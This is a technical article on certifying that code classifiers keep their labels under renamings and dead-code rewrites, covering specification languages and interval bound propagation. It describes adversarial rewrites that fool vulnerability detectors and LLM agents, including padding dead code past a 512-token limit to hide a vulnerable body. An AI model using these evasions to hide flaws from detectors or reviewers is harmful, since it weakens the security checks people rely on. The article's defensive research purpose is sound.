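# Certified robustness of code models to renamings and rewrites of programs

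## What a certificate for a code model claims

A code model is a neural network that takes all or part of a program as input. Many code models are classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list. In defect detection, the label indicates whether a function contains a bug or a security flaw; in clone detection, whether two fragments do the same job; and in malware detection, whether a program is hostile. Programmers can write the same behaviour in many ways, and the label should be the same for all of them, but often it is not. Renaming a variable or adding a statement that never runs can change the label even though the program behaves exactly as before. Work on certified robustness aims to prove that this cannot happen. A certificate for a given program states that no combination of edits from a stated set changes the model's label for it.

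The simplest case is consistent renaming, which replaces an identifier (a name the programmer chose, such as that of a variable or function) with the same new name wherever it occurs. This normally leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but it can change a model's output. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, give an example with CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on source code and widely used for defect detection. The input is a short C function, `av_fft_init`, which allocates a block of memory, tries to initialise it, and frees it if that fails. CodeBERT classifies the function as defective, but renaming the parameter `nbits` to `mp3` and `inverse` to `CPUArchState` changes the classification to not defective.

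An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that the model's label changes while the correct label stays the same. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (2019) gives one for a model that predicts what a function does from its body. The model predicted "escape" for a function that replaces special characters in a string. When the parameter `txt` was renamed to `expres`, it predicted "contains", and when `txt` was renamed to `claimed`, it predicted "done".

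### How sensitive the models still are

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2022) found that renaming lowered performance by an average of 8.9% in defect detection and 12.3% in code classification. Newer models are still affected, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) made 48,182 rewritten versions of 23,144 functions, with one edit in each. Negating a branch condition lowered the classifiers' performance by 15.8% on average, while splitting a compound condition lowered it by only 1.3%. UniXcoder lost just 0.1% across the rewrites. In a separate test, replacing all variables, parameters and strings with placeholders such as `VAR0` reduced balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on vulnerable and on safe functions, by about 1%. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code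 Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested models on predicting program output. After renaming, Gemini 3 fell from 100.0% to 68.1%, while GPT-5.2 rose slightly from 97.1% to 98.5%.

The most recent figures concern agents, language models with tools for searching and reading a whole repository. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (October 2026), Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues asked agents to find a flaw and build an input that triggers it. Mean success over nine pairings of model and software harness was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% under six synthetic edits of the sort used in older robustness tests, and 19.1% under 21 "natural" rewrites, patterns that the team had mined from real commits. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, dropped from 63.3% to 36.8% under natural rewrites, to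 20.0% with three of them combined, and to 30.0% with renaming alone. Zhu and colleagues checked equivalence with test suites and fuzzing (running the code on masses of generated inputs), which gives good evidence but not proof. When they reviewed 63 of the rewrites by hand, they found five that changed how the code handled null pointers.

A month later, Tian, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* that after they rewrote the programs, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 found 45.0% of known vulnerabilities, down from 100%, and Codex with GPT-6.1-sol found 30.0%, down from 62.5%. The rewritten programs passed all 10,062 project tests. When they only renamed identifiers, Codex still found 55.0%.

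So renaming lowers performance by about one point in one experiment and more than thirty in another. The experiments use different models and tasks, but the choice of names matters too. Zhu and colleagues compared names generated by a fixed rule with names that a coding agent had picked to suit the context, and the agent's more misleading names did more harm. Rewrites chosen at random do less harm. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, drew rewrites of Python repositories at random, without looking at how the agent responded. The share of issues that agents resolved fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was significant in 6 of 16 set-ups. As they point out, an adversary who can see the results and pick the worst variants can only do more damage. A measured drop is therefore a lower bound on the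 worst case, and it depends on how thoroughly the experimenters searched for harmful variants.

### Why surviving an attack proves little

An attack is a search procedure that takes a program the model labels correctly and tries altered versions of it, often guided by the model's scores or gradients, until it finds one the model mislabels or runs out of tries. Finding one proves that the model is not robust on that program. If the attack finds none, the versions it didn't try remain unchecked. For example, if each of a function's ten local variables can keep its name or take any of 1,000 others, there are 1,001¹⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰, ignoring name clashes.

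The perturbation space is the set of all versions that the permitted edits can produce. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, measured how much an attack can miss by choosing spaces small enough to try every member. They worked with English text rather than code. One of their models reads sentences from film reviews character by character and labels them positive or negative. The permitted edits are one inserted character and one substituted character, each from a neighbouring key, to imitate typos. After training against HotFlip, a gradient-guided attack, the model labelled 70.4% of test sentences correctly under that attack. When Zhang and colleagues tried every variant, it labelled all variants correctly for 33.4% of the sentences.

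Training raised the score under HotFlip by 19.4 points compared with an ordinary model, but the score over all variants by only 9.0, so a good part of the apparent gain was resistance to HotFlip in particular. The gap between the two scores can be smaller. A news-topic model given the same kind of training scored 85.9% under HotFlip and 82.6% over all variants. The attack score alone doesn't show whether the gap is wide or narrow.

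A certificate covers the whole space. Write F for the model, x for the program, y for its correct label and S(x) for the perturbation space, which includes x itself because making no edit is allowed. The claim is then

for every z in S(x), F(z) = y.

A certificate covers one program, one model with fixed weights, and one S, which someone has to write down beforehand, for instance in a small match-and-replace language with a budget (maximum number of uses) for each edit. The certificate no longer holds if the model is retrained, and a certificate for one function does not cover the function next to it. The current definition does not cover agents, because they produce reports and patches rather than labels and may answer differently on each run.

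The same contrast can be stated in terms of the loss, a number used in both training and testing that grows as the model's output gets worse. The worst case is the maximum loss over all z in S(x). The loss on any variant that an attack finds is a lower bound on that maximum, but a proof needs an upper bound.

### Soundness, and three kinds of accuracy

A certification method is sound if it never certifies a program x when the model gives some member of S(x) a different label. A sound method may still fail to certify programs on which the model is robust, and usually does. Since S(x) is too large to enumerate, the proof methods that Zhang and colleagues build on check the model on a larger set that contains S(x) and has a simpler shape. If the label is y everywhere on the larger set, it is y on S(x) as well. If the check fails, the failure may come from a point that corresponds to no variant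 of the program, and the method then has to decline to certify the program even though the model is robust on it. A method that declined every program would be sound but useless, so one also has to count the certificates.

There are three such counts, each a share of the test set:

- **Certified accuracy** counts the programs that the model classifies correctly and for which the method issues a certificate.
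- **Exhaustive accuracy** counts the programs that the model classifies correctly on every variant. It is the true figure, and finding it means trying them all.
- **Attack accuracy** counts the programs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack has done its work.

Suppose a made-up test set of ten programs comes out as follows.

| Programs | Label on the original | Labels on all variants | Attack | Certificate |
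|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | all right | finds nothing | issued |
| 5 and 6 | right | all right | finds nothing | declined |
| 7 and 8 | right | some wrong | finds nothing | declined |
| 9 | right | some wrong | finds a wrong label | declined |
| 10 | wrong | some wrong | not needed | declined |

Ordinary accuracy is 90%, attack accuracy is 80%, exhaustive accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%. Certified accuracy can never exceed exhaustive accuracy, because soundness guarantees that the model is right on all variants of every correctly classified program with a certificate. Exhaustive accuracy can never exceed attack accuracy, because a model that is right on all variants is right on whichever ones the attack tries. With a real code model, nobody can usually compute exhaustive accuracy, so the other two figures would show only that it lies between 40% and 80%. The model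 is right on all variants of programs 5 and 6, but the proof is too loose to certify them. Programs 7 and 8 count towards attack accuracy only because the attack fails to find the variants that the model gets wrong.

If an attack that stays inside S(x) changes the model's label for a program with a deterministic certificate, the proof or its implementation contains a mistake.

Certified accuracy can equal both exhaustive and attack accuracy. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) describes a toy task in which a network must tell whether the first and last words of a short sequence are the same, while an adversary may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. Certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences was 100%, so exhaustive and attack accuracy must be 100% too. The task was made for this purpose and used random words, which do not resemble a program.

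### Proofs that hold, and proofs that hold with high probability

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds for every number inside the network, layer by layer, over all variants at once. If the lower bound on the correct label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, no variant can change the answer. This proof is deterministic, so the guarantee holds unless there is an error in the software or the arithmetic.

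Randomized smoothing replaces the model with a majority vote over the labels it gives to many randomly altered copies of the program. The method then uses the size of the majority to calculate a certified radius, the largest number of changes that provably cannot overturn the vote. The certificate applies only to this vote, and the original model (the base classifier) may be as fragile as before.

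A certificate is also statistical, because the theory requires the share of votes over all possible random copies, and anyone running the method sees only a sample. Han and colleagues, for example, show votes over 100 copies. If all 100 return "vulnerable", the true share could still be below 100%. If it were p, all 100 votes would be "vulnerable" with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is about one in a thousand for p = 0.933. One can therefore put the share at 93.3% or more and accept a 0.1% chance that the sample was a lucky one. A certificate based on this figure has the same chance of being wrong, so one should expect up to one false certificate in a run over 1,000 programs. More copies give a tighter bound at the same risk but require more runs of the model.

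This guarantee is easy to confuse with a statistical guarantee about average success. Mahmud and colleagues describe intervals that contain, with a stated probability, an agent's average success over a distribution of rewrites. A model that failed on one variant in a million would have an almost perfect average but would still not qualify for a certificate. In smoothing, only the estimate of the vote depends on chance, and the certificate's claim still covers every variant within the radius.

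### An unchanged label may be a wrong one

The formula above requires the label to stay the same across S(x) and to be the correct label y. Han and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of certified robustness. On a test set with known labels, one can check both, as certified accuracy does. In use, nobody knows y, so a method can certify only that the answer does not change, that is, F(z) = F(x).

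A model that returned "vulnerable" for everything would earn that certificate on every program, for any edits. CodeLlama-13B came close to this when Li and colleagues prompted it without fine-tuning. It flagged every vulnerable function in their newly collected test data and nearly every safe one. UniXcoder, whose predictions barely changed under the rewrites, performed much better, but on the same data it missed about 41% of the vulnerable functions, and about 93% of its alarms were false.

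In the opening example, the answer counted as correct may be wrong. Han and colleagues accept CodeBERT's first answer, "Yes", because, they say, `av_fft_init` may return a dangling pointer (a pointer to memory already freed). But in FFmpeg, the library whose naming style the function follows, `av_freep` frees the memory and sets the pointer to null, so on failure the caller would get a null pointer, which is ordinary practice in C. Unless the function has some other defect, the model was wrong before the renaming and right after it, and a certificate for the original program would have guaranteed the wrong answer.

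## Stating the set of edits to be covered

A certificate is only as precise as the definition of its perturbation space S(x). "Renamings and some dead code" is too vague because it doesn't specify which names can change, how much dead code can be added, or whether both edits can occur together. A complete list would be exact but could contain billions of programs. Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems with a small language in which a few rules define the whole set.

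### Match and replace

A rule, or transformation, is a pair T = (φ, f). The match function φ takes a piece of the input and returns 1 if the rule applies there and 0 if it does not. In practice it is a regular expression, a search pattern for text. The replace function f takes a matched piece and returns the set of strings that may stand in its place. A specification is a set of rules with budgets,

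S = {(T₁, δ₁), …, (Tₙ, δₙ)},

where δᵢ is the largest number of times one may use Tᵢ.

One of their rules deletes common words such as "are" and "at". With a budget of 1, the sentence "They are at school" has three variants: itself, "They at school" and "They are school". A budget of 2 adds "They school". A budget of 3 adds nothing, since the rule can delete only two of the sentence's words.

To build a variant, one picks non-overlapping matches in the original string, at most δᵢ for rule i, and simultaneously replaces each with a member of its replacement set. Suppose one rule turns "nice" into "enjoyable" or "pleasant", another swaps two neighbouring vowels, and each has a budget of 1. "This house is nice" then has six variants, including "This huose is pleasant". "This house is plaesant" is not among them, because the "ea" in "pleasant" was not in the original sentence.

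### Three rules for a small program

Zhang and colleagues tested the language on English news and film reviews, but nothing in the definition is particular to English. Here is a C function that counts how many of eight numbers exceed 9:

```c
int count_big(int *a) {
    int k = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < 8; i++) {
        if (a[i] > 9) { k++; }
    }
    return k;
}
```

Three rules for it could look like this, with tokens (names, numbers, operators and brackets) as the units:

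| Rule | Match | Replacement | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | one occurrence of `i`, `k` or `a` | one of five other names listed for that variable | 9 |
| Insert a dead statement | a `;` that ends a statement | `; if (0) { int t = 0; }` | 1 |
| Swap an operator | `++` | `+= 1` | 2 |

The match function for the dead-statement rule needs information from a parser, because a regular expression that matches only `;` also finds places where a statement cannot safely be inserted. Two of the five semicolons in the example function are inside the header of the `for` loop, where an insertion would break the program. In `if (x) y = 1; else z = 2;`, the first semicolon does end a statement, and the code still compiles if the dead statement is inserted after it, but the `else` then belongs to `if (0)`, so `z = 2` always runs. An alternative is to define the rules on trees instead of strings. *Certified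 Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) does this for the parse trees of English sentences but does not test it on the syntax trees of programs.

The ban on overlaps also excludes some combinations of edits that a programmer could make one after the other. Suppose a fourth rule turns `(a[i] > 9)` into `(9 < a[i])`. Its match includes an occurrence of `i`, so no variant can both flip the comparison and rename `i` everywhere.

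### Edits made one after another

That is how the adversary works in the paper by Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*. They studied models that predict the name of a Java or Python method from its body. Their adversary chooses k transformations t₁, …, tₖ and a parameter for each, such as a new name, and computes

tₖ(rₖ, … t₂(r₂, t₁(r₁, x))).

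Each step acts on the result of the previous step. If doing nothing counts as a transformation, the adversary can make up to k edits. The steps change the abstract syntax tree, the tree of statements and expressions that a compiler builds from the text, so a single step can rename a variable wherever it occurs. The step replaces each occurrence with the same hole, and the adversary uses the model's gradients to choose one name to fill it. Different holes must get different names.

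With the same string rules and budgets, the step-by-step adversary can produce everything the parallel definition allows, because non-overlapping replacements give the same result when made one at a time. It can also produce "plaesant" and the flipped comparison with a renamed `i`, neither of which is covered by a certificate for the parallel set. Zhang and colleagues accept the restriction to non-overlapping replacements because it guarantees that each character takes part in at most one edit. The bounds behind their training method, A3T, rely on this guarantee. ARC, the certifier in their 2021 paper, has the same restriction.

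Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence of transformations is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input's size. Their proof relies on an artificial transformation that changes the values a program assigns and on a loss function constructed for the proof, so it does not show that renaming and dead code are this hard. Still, eight transformations and five steps give 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences, not counting the choice of names. The team tried ten sequences per program. In one experiment they went up to 50, and the model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall over the words of the predicted name) fell from 29.7 to 27.4. They describe the attack as saturating, but 50 sequences are 0.15% of the total, and a certificate would have to cover every sequence.

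### When a renaming is valid

Replacing only one occurrence of `k` in `count_big` produces a program that does not compile, whereas a film review still makes sense after one "nice" is replaced with "pleasant". A valid renaming has to satisfy several conditions, each involving more than one place in the code.

A renaming must change every occurrence of the variable and nothing else. Spelling alone does not reliably identify these occurrences. In C, for example, a local variable `size` is unrelated to the field in `p->size`, and a string or comment may contain the same letters. The new name must be a legal identifier, not a keyword, and must not collide with another name in the same scope. For example, if a function has a parameter `a`, the compiler would reject renaming its local variable `k` to `a`.

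Capture is more dangerous, because the compiler may accept the result. If `k` becomes `i` throughout `count_big`, the renaming is consistent and the C code compiles. But `i++` inside the loop now increments the loop counter, so the function skips a number each time it finds a large one and always returns 0.

Finally, other code may depend on the name. Local variables are usually safe to rename. Parameters are safe in C, but in Python a caller can write `f(width=3)`, and that call fails once `width` is renamed. Functions, global variables and fields are visible well beyond the function given to the model. One of the eight transformations of Ramakrishnan and colleagues renames a field inside a single method, although other methods of the class may use the field too. This is defensible if we assume the same change is made in the rest of the project, since the model is given only that method.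 A certificate for this transformation then applies to an attacker who controls the whole project, and the specification should state this.

The match-and-replace language cannot express such conditions between distant places, because its formal definition gives each match its own replacement and lets no choice restrict another. One could get around this by matching the whole program at once and listing every valid renaming as a replacement, with a budget of 1, but this requires the huge list that the language was meant to avoid. With a vocabulary of 15,000, the size that Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, there are roughly 15,000³, or 3.4 × 10¹², ways to name the arguments of a three-argument function.

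### Rewrites that need an analysis of the program

Other edits preserve behaviour only in some contexts. Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 papers that test code models with supposedly equivalent programs, and counted 121 transformations. Several of the simplest ones need care:

- `i++` and `++i` are interchangeable as statements, but `a[i++]` and `a[++i]` read different elements.
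- `a += b` and `a = a + b` give the same number. If `a` is a Python list, the short form changes the existing list, which other variables may share, and the long form makes a new one.
- Swapping two neighbouring statements is safe only if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes, and if their order has no other visible effect.

Checking the last condition requires a data-flow analysis, which traces where values come from and where they go. No analysis is correct for every program, since pointers and calls to unknown functions can hide a dependency. If the analysis is conservative, it excludes some valid swaps and the certificate covers less than it could. An analysis that misses dependencies lets invalid swaps into S(x).

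Dead code poses a different problem because a function has a fixed number of variables to rename but room for any number of statements that never run. Suppose a detector reads only the first 512 tokens of a function. An attacker can fill that space with dead code and push the original body out of view. A vulnerable function and a safe one with the same signature would then look identical to the detector. It could not classify both correctly, so it cannot be robust on both if the amount of dead code is unlimited.

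Limiting the number of insertions does not help if each insertion can be any length. Asgari and colleagues list edits that copy code from unrelated programs into branches that never run. Ramakrishnan and colleagues allow only `if (false) { int … = 0; }` at the beginning or end of a method, where only the variable name can vary. Even this edit needs a check in Java, because the compiler rejects a statement placed after a final `return`.

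### Renaming together or one occurrence at a time

The function `count_big` shows how much the consistency condition matters. The variable `i` occurs four times, `k` three times and `a` twice. Let each have six possible names, its present one and five others, and let the three pools be disjoint, so that no choice can cause a collision or capture. Consistent renaming involves one choice per variable:

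6³ = 216 programs.

The rename rule in the match-and-replace language involves one choice per occurrence, and there are nine:

6⁹ = 10,077,696 strings.

(If the three variables shared one pool of six names, they would need three different ones, and only 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 consistent renamings would remain.) Adding the other two rules multiplies both counts by 16, to 3,456 programs and 161,243,136 strings. There are four options for the dead statement (three places or none) and four for the two `++` operators, since each can be changed or left as it is.

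The ten million strings include all 216 consistent renamings, so a certifier that ignores consistency is still sound, but it will succeed less often. Only one in every 46,656 strings is a consistent renaming. The others contain things like `int k = 0;` followed by `c++;` and `return m;`, and they do not compile unless the file declares global variables called `c` and `m`. They have no correct label, and an attacker would gain nothing by submitting them. Yet the proof fails if the model gives even one of them a different label, so the model must give the same label to millions of strings that will never occur in use.

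### Three measures of size

Budgets per rule are one way to limit a perturbation space. Another is to limit the number of identifiers that change, however often each occurs. A third is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the least number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) is about certificates of this last kind. The measures give very different sizes to the same edits of `count_big`:

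| Edit | Uses of a rule | Identifiers changed | Edit distance in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `a` | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rename `i` | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Rename all three variables | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Insert `if (0) { int t = 0; }` | 1 | outside the measure | 11 |
| Replace `k++` with `k += 1` | 1 | outside the measure | 2 |
| Replace `i < 8` with `i <= 8` | no rule for it | outside the measure | 1 |

Of the three, only rule budgets can cover a mixed attack and still exclude changes of behaviour. They do not cover any edit for which nobody wrote a rule. If the rule works on single occurrences, renaming a variable that occurs often also counts as a large change. With a rename budget of 2, `count_big` has 946 variants (1 + 9 × 5 + 36 × 25), of which only six are consistent renamings, namely the original and the five that rename `a`. Covering the renaming of any one variable requires a budget of 4, which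 gives a set of 90,196 strings, 16 of them consistent.

Counting identifiers removes this waste. A limit of one identifier gives exactly those 16 programs, a limit of two gives 91, and a limit of three gives all 216. Each renamed variable counts once, however often it occurs. This is the natural measure for an attacker who only renames, because an editor can rename a variable everywhere with one command. The resulting certificate does not cover inserting even one dead statement.

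Edit distance needs no list of rules, so it covers small edits that nobody thought of, including changes to comments if the model's input includes them. It misses long insertions and renamings of frequently used variables. The number of edits also depends on the unit: in the earlier example of a fooled model, renaming `txt` to `expres` takes one substitution per occurrence if each name is a token, but five edits per occurrence if the units are characters.

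For vulnerability detection, edit distance has a more serious drawback. The one-token change in the last line of the table makes the loop read a ninth number, which is a memory error if the array has only eight. In that case, a detector with a certificate of radius 1 for the original function must give both versions the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, collected 26,200 C functions, half of them vulnerable and half their patched versions. Six detectors trained on a standard dataset did worse on average than random guessing at telling them apart. A certificate whose radius is larger than the patch would guarantee that the detector can't tell the two versions apart. This is less of a problem for malware detection, since changing one byte of a malicious program rarely makes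 it harmless.

### Faults to look for in a specification

Some specifications include edits that change a program's behaviour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues count inserting a print statement as semantics-preserving, though the new program prints something the old one did not. This was one of their strongest edits. Used alone, with the printed text chosen by gradients, it lowered the F1 score of code2seq, a model that reads paths through the syntax tree, from 41.4 to 31.2. Asgari and colleagues classify print statements as dead code, although these statements run. Their review also treats `b = -10;` and `b = b - 10` as equivalent assignments, which is true only if `b` was 0 beforehand (the first may have been meant as `b -= 10`).

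How much such a fault matters depends on the label. Risse and Böhme call an edit semantics-preserving if it leaves the vulnerability label unchanged, even if it changes what the program does. By that standard, a test of a vulnerability detector may include edits that add a harmless print statement. Including them makes certificates harder to get, but the certificates remain valid. If S(x) contains an edit that changes the correct label, however, a model certified never to change its answer on S(x) must be wrong on at least one program in it.

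The opposite fault is to leave out edits that an attacker can make. The testing literature is a poor guide to which edits to include, because it covers some of them rarely. In the review by Asgari and colleagues, 86.5% of the papers renamed identifiers and 64.5% inserted dead code, but only 6% exchanged one library function for another, and fewer than one in ten changed comments. Risse and Böhme tested whether robustness to some edits carries over to others, using 11 edits and six detectors. When they applied the same edit to the training and test data, the detectors regained on average 69.0% of the lost performance on one dataset and 66.2% on the other. When the test data had a different edit, training on edited code lowered scores further. These detectors had no certificates, but the result gives little reason to expect that a model certified for renaming will withstand the insertion of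 dead code.

A budget can also be too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues set theirs to 1 or 2 per rule, and for news articles they confined the edits to the first 30 or 35 characters. They needed sets small enough to enumerate, and the sets grow quickly. Up to four deletions and two substitutions in 30 characters give 7,499,469 variants, and four deletions and one substitution anywhere in a 300-character text give 20,252,321,116. Two typos is also a realistic budget for a short piece of English.

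In code, an attacker with a refactoring tool can rename every local variable as easily as one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues measured how additional edits affect a model that reads Java methods as sequences of tokens. Its F1 score was 37.8 on the original code, 23.3 after the worst single edit they found, and 11.5 after the worst of the five-step sequences they sampled. A certificate for one edit would not have covered the five-step sequences.

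## Bounding all renamings at once with intervals

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for analysing programs, lets researchers draw conclusions about trillions of renamings without trying each one. The method calculates with simple sets that contain the possible values, such as all numbers from 0.1 to 0.15, instead of with single values. Each step turns one set into another that contains every result the step could produce, so anything true of all members of the last set is true of every real outcome.

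*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) calls a rule for an operation sound if its output set contains every result the operation can produce from the input set, and notes that a chain of sound rules is also sound. With a sound rule for each kind of layer, one therefore doesn't need a new proof for each network.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the version in which every set is an interval, or a box made of one interval per coordinate. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) developed it on image classifiers in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They estimated that it takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* applied it to film reviews, which had a median of 10³¹ variants each, but neither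 paper tested it on source code.

### From names to boxes

A neural network first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers, in a table. If the old and new names take up the same number of tokens, renaming a variable only changes the embeddings at the positions where the variable occurs. But CodeBERT and similar models split rare names into pieces, so a renaming can also lengthen the input and shift everything after it, which boxes at fixed positions do not cover.

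The box for one position spans the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate across the embeddings of all allowed names. In a one-dimensional example from Zhang and colleagues, two words at 0.1 and 0.15 give the interval [0.1, 0.15]. With two coordinates, names at (0, 1) and (1, 0) give a whole square. The proof has to cover all of it, including the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), which don't correspond to any name.

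### Pushing the box through the layers

An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. Write each input interval as a centre μ and a radius r. The output intervals then have

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed. The same rule can be stated in terms of signs: to get the lower bound, multiply each positive weight by the lower end of its input and each negative weight by the upper end. For 3x − 2y with x in [1, 2] and y in [0, 1], the lower bound is 3 × 1 − 2 × 1 = 1 and the upper bound is 3 × 2 − 2 × 0 = 6. The other form gives centre 3.5 and radius 2.5, which is the same interval.

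Most activation functions never decrease, so applying the function to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, turns [−1, 2] into [0, 2]. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* added rules for two operations that language models need. The product of two intervals lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their ends. A softmax output, which is one score's share of a total, is largest when that score is at its upper end and all others are at their lower ends.

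The last layer produces an interval for each label's score, and the proof succeeds if the correct label's lower bound is above every other label's upper bound. *TorchLean* (2026), a formalisation of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, proves this final step as a theorem. Its checker only needs to confirm that the reported bounds enclose the network's outputs and apply the theorem.

All these rules assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. A careful implementation therefore rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. Xie and Alanwar (2026) rechecked most of their certificates this way in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*.

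### An example small enough to do by hand

A made-up detector looks at two names in the call `memset(buf, 0, n)`. The buffer may be called `buf`, `dst` or `out`, with one-dimensional embeddings 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The length may be called `n`, `len` or `size`, with embeddings 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Together, these choices give nine programs. Let x₁ be the embedding of the buffer's name and x₂ the embedding of the length's name, and suppose the correct label is "vulnerable".

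The first layer computes two sums, z₁ and z₂, and applies ReLU to each. The second layer turns the results, h₁ and h₂, into two scores.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | Range over the nine programs |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| z₁ = x₁ + x₂ | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| z₂ = x₁ − x₂ | −0.3 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| h₁ = ReLU(z₁) | 0.3 to 1.1 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
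| h₂ = ReLU(z₂) | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 |
| "vulnerable" score = h₁ + h₂ + 0.4 | 0.7 to 2.0 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| "safe" score = 2h₂ | 0 to 1.0 | 0 to 1.0 |

For z₂, for instance, the centre is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and the radius is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

The final test compares 0.7 with 1.0 and fails, even though the detector labels all nine programs correctly and the "vulnerable" score always exceeds the "safe" score by at least 0.6. The test fails because it compares worst cases that cannot occur together. The "safe" score reaches 1.0 only for `out` and `n`, and for those names the "vulnerable" score is 1.6.

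Gowal and colleagues reduce this loss by subtracting the two scores before bounding them. The margin, meaning the correct score minus the other one, is

(h₁ + h₂ + 0.4) − 2h₂ = h₁ − h₂ + 0.4.

Its lower bound is 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.2, which is positive, so the detector is certified for all nine programs. The bound is still well below the true minimum of 0.6, because h₁ = 0.3 and h₂ = 0.5 cannot occur together either.

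### Two uses of one variable

In that example each name occurs once. Programs normally use a variable several times, and then intervals can fail on a much simpler network. Suppose that a variable has two allowed names, with embeddings 0.1 and 0.15, and that the margin is

0.03 + e(first use) − e(second use).

A consistent renaming gives both uses the same embedding, so the difference is always 0, the margin is always 0.03, and the model is robust. But interval arithmetic subtracts [0.1, 0.15] from [0.1, 0.15] and gets [−0.05, 0.05]. The lower bound on the margin is then −0.02, so the proof fails.

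The textbook has the same example without the names. A network that computes x + (−x) always returns 0, but for inputs in [0, 1] interval arithmetic gives the bounds [−1, 1]. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) lists copying a value as an operation with its own rule. The copy (x, x) lies on a diagonal line, but its interval version is the full square, in which the two coordinates vary independently.

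English synonyms can be chosen independently at each position, so *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* lets every position vary on its own. In a program, the same boxes describe the rule that renames single occurrences, which gives ten million strings for `count_big`, most of which don't compile. A sharper analysis of those strings would not help, because the model does change its answer on at least one of them. If the first use has the name at 0.1 and the second has the name at 0.15, the margin is −0.02, but the resulting string isn't a valid program.

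### Adding up the occurrences first

If a network's first layer is linear, changing the order of two operations fixes the problem. The method below is derived from the interval rules, and no one has tested it on code.

Consider one unit of the first layer, before its activation. Let w_p be the weights that connect the token at position p to this unit, and let a variable v occur at the positions P_v. If v is called n, its occurrences together contribute

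Σ w_p · e(n) = W_v · e(n), where W_v = Σ w_p and both sums run over the positions in P_v.

The weights can therefore be added up once per variable. If N_v is the set of names allowed for v, and c is the contribution of everything that stays fixed, the unit's lower bound is

c + Σ_v min over n in N_v of W_v · e(n),

and the upper bound has max in place of min. Ordinary IBP takes a minimum at every occurrence and then adds, which can never give a higher lower bound. If no two variables share an allowed name, the new bounds are exact for this unit, because some consistent renaming reaches each of them. If the lists overlap, the bounds also cover renamings in which two variables clash, so they remain sound but may be looser. In the failed proof above, the weights are 1 and −1. They add up to 0, both bounds on the margin are 0.03, and the proof succeeds.

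With one-dimensional embeddings, adding up the weights of a variable's occurrences before computing the interval multiplies its width by |Σ w_p| / Σ |w_p|, which depends on the signs of the weights. Suppose the four occurrences of `i` in `count_big` have weights 0.5, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.3, and the allowed embeddings span 0.05. Treating the occurrences separately gives an interval of width 1.5 × 0.05 = 0.075, while adding the weights first gives 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If all the weights have the same sign, the two widths are equal. So if a model simply averages the embeddings of all tokens, treating the occurrences as independent doesn't widen the interval at that step.

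The closest published precedent is *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), on English text. They pass every version of a sentence with one word or character substituted through the first layer, then take the minimum and maximum of the outputs. To cover up to δ substitutions, they multiply the change caused by each single substitution by δ. Their argument still works if "one substitution" means renaming one variable at all its occurrences, which gives a certificate for up to δ renamed identifiers, however often each occurs.

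A linear first layer allows a tighter bound than stretching. For each variable, one computes the largest drop that renaming it can cause in the unit's value, then subtracts the δ largest of these drops from that value. If three variables can cause drops of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05 and δ is 2, stretching allows for a drop of 0.6, while this calculation allows for a drop of 0.4.

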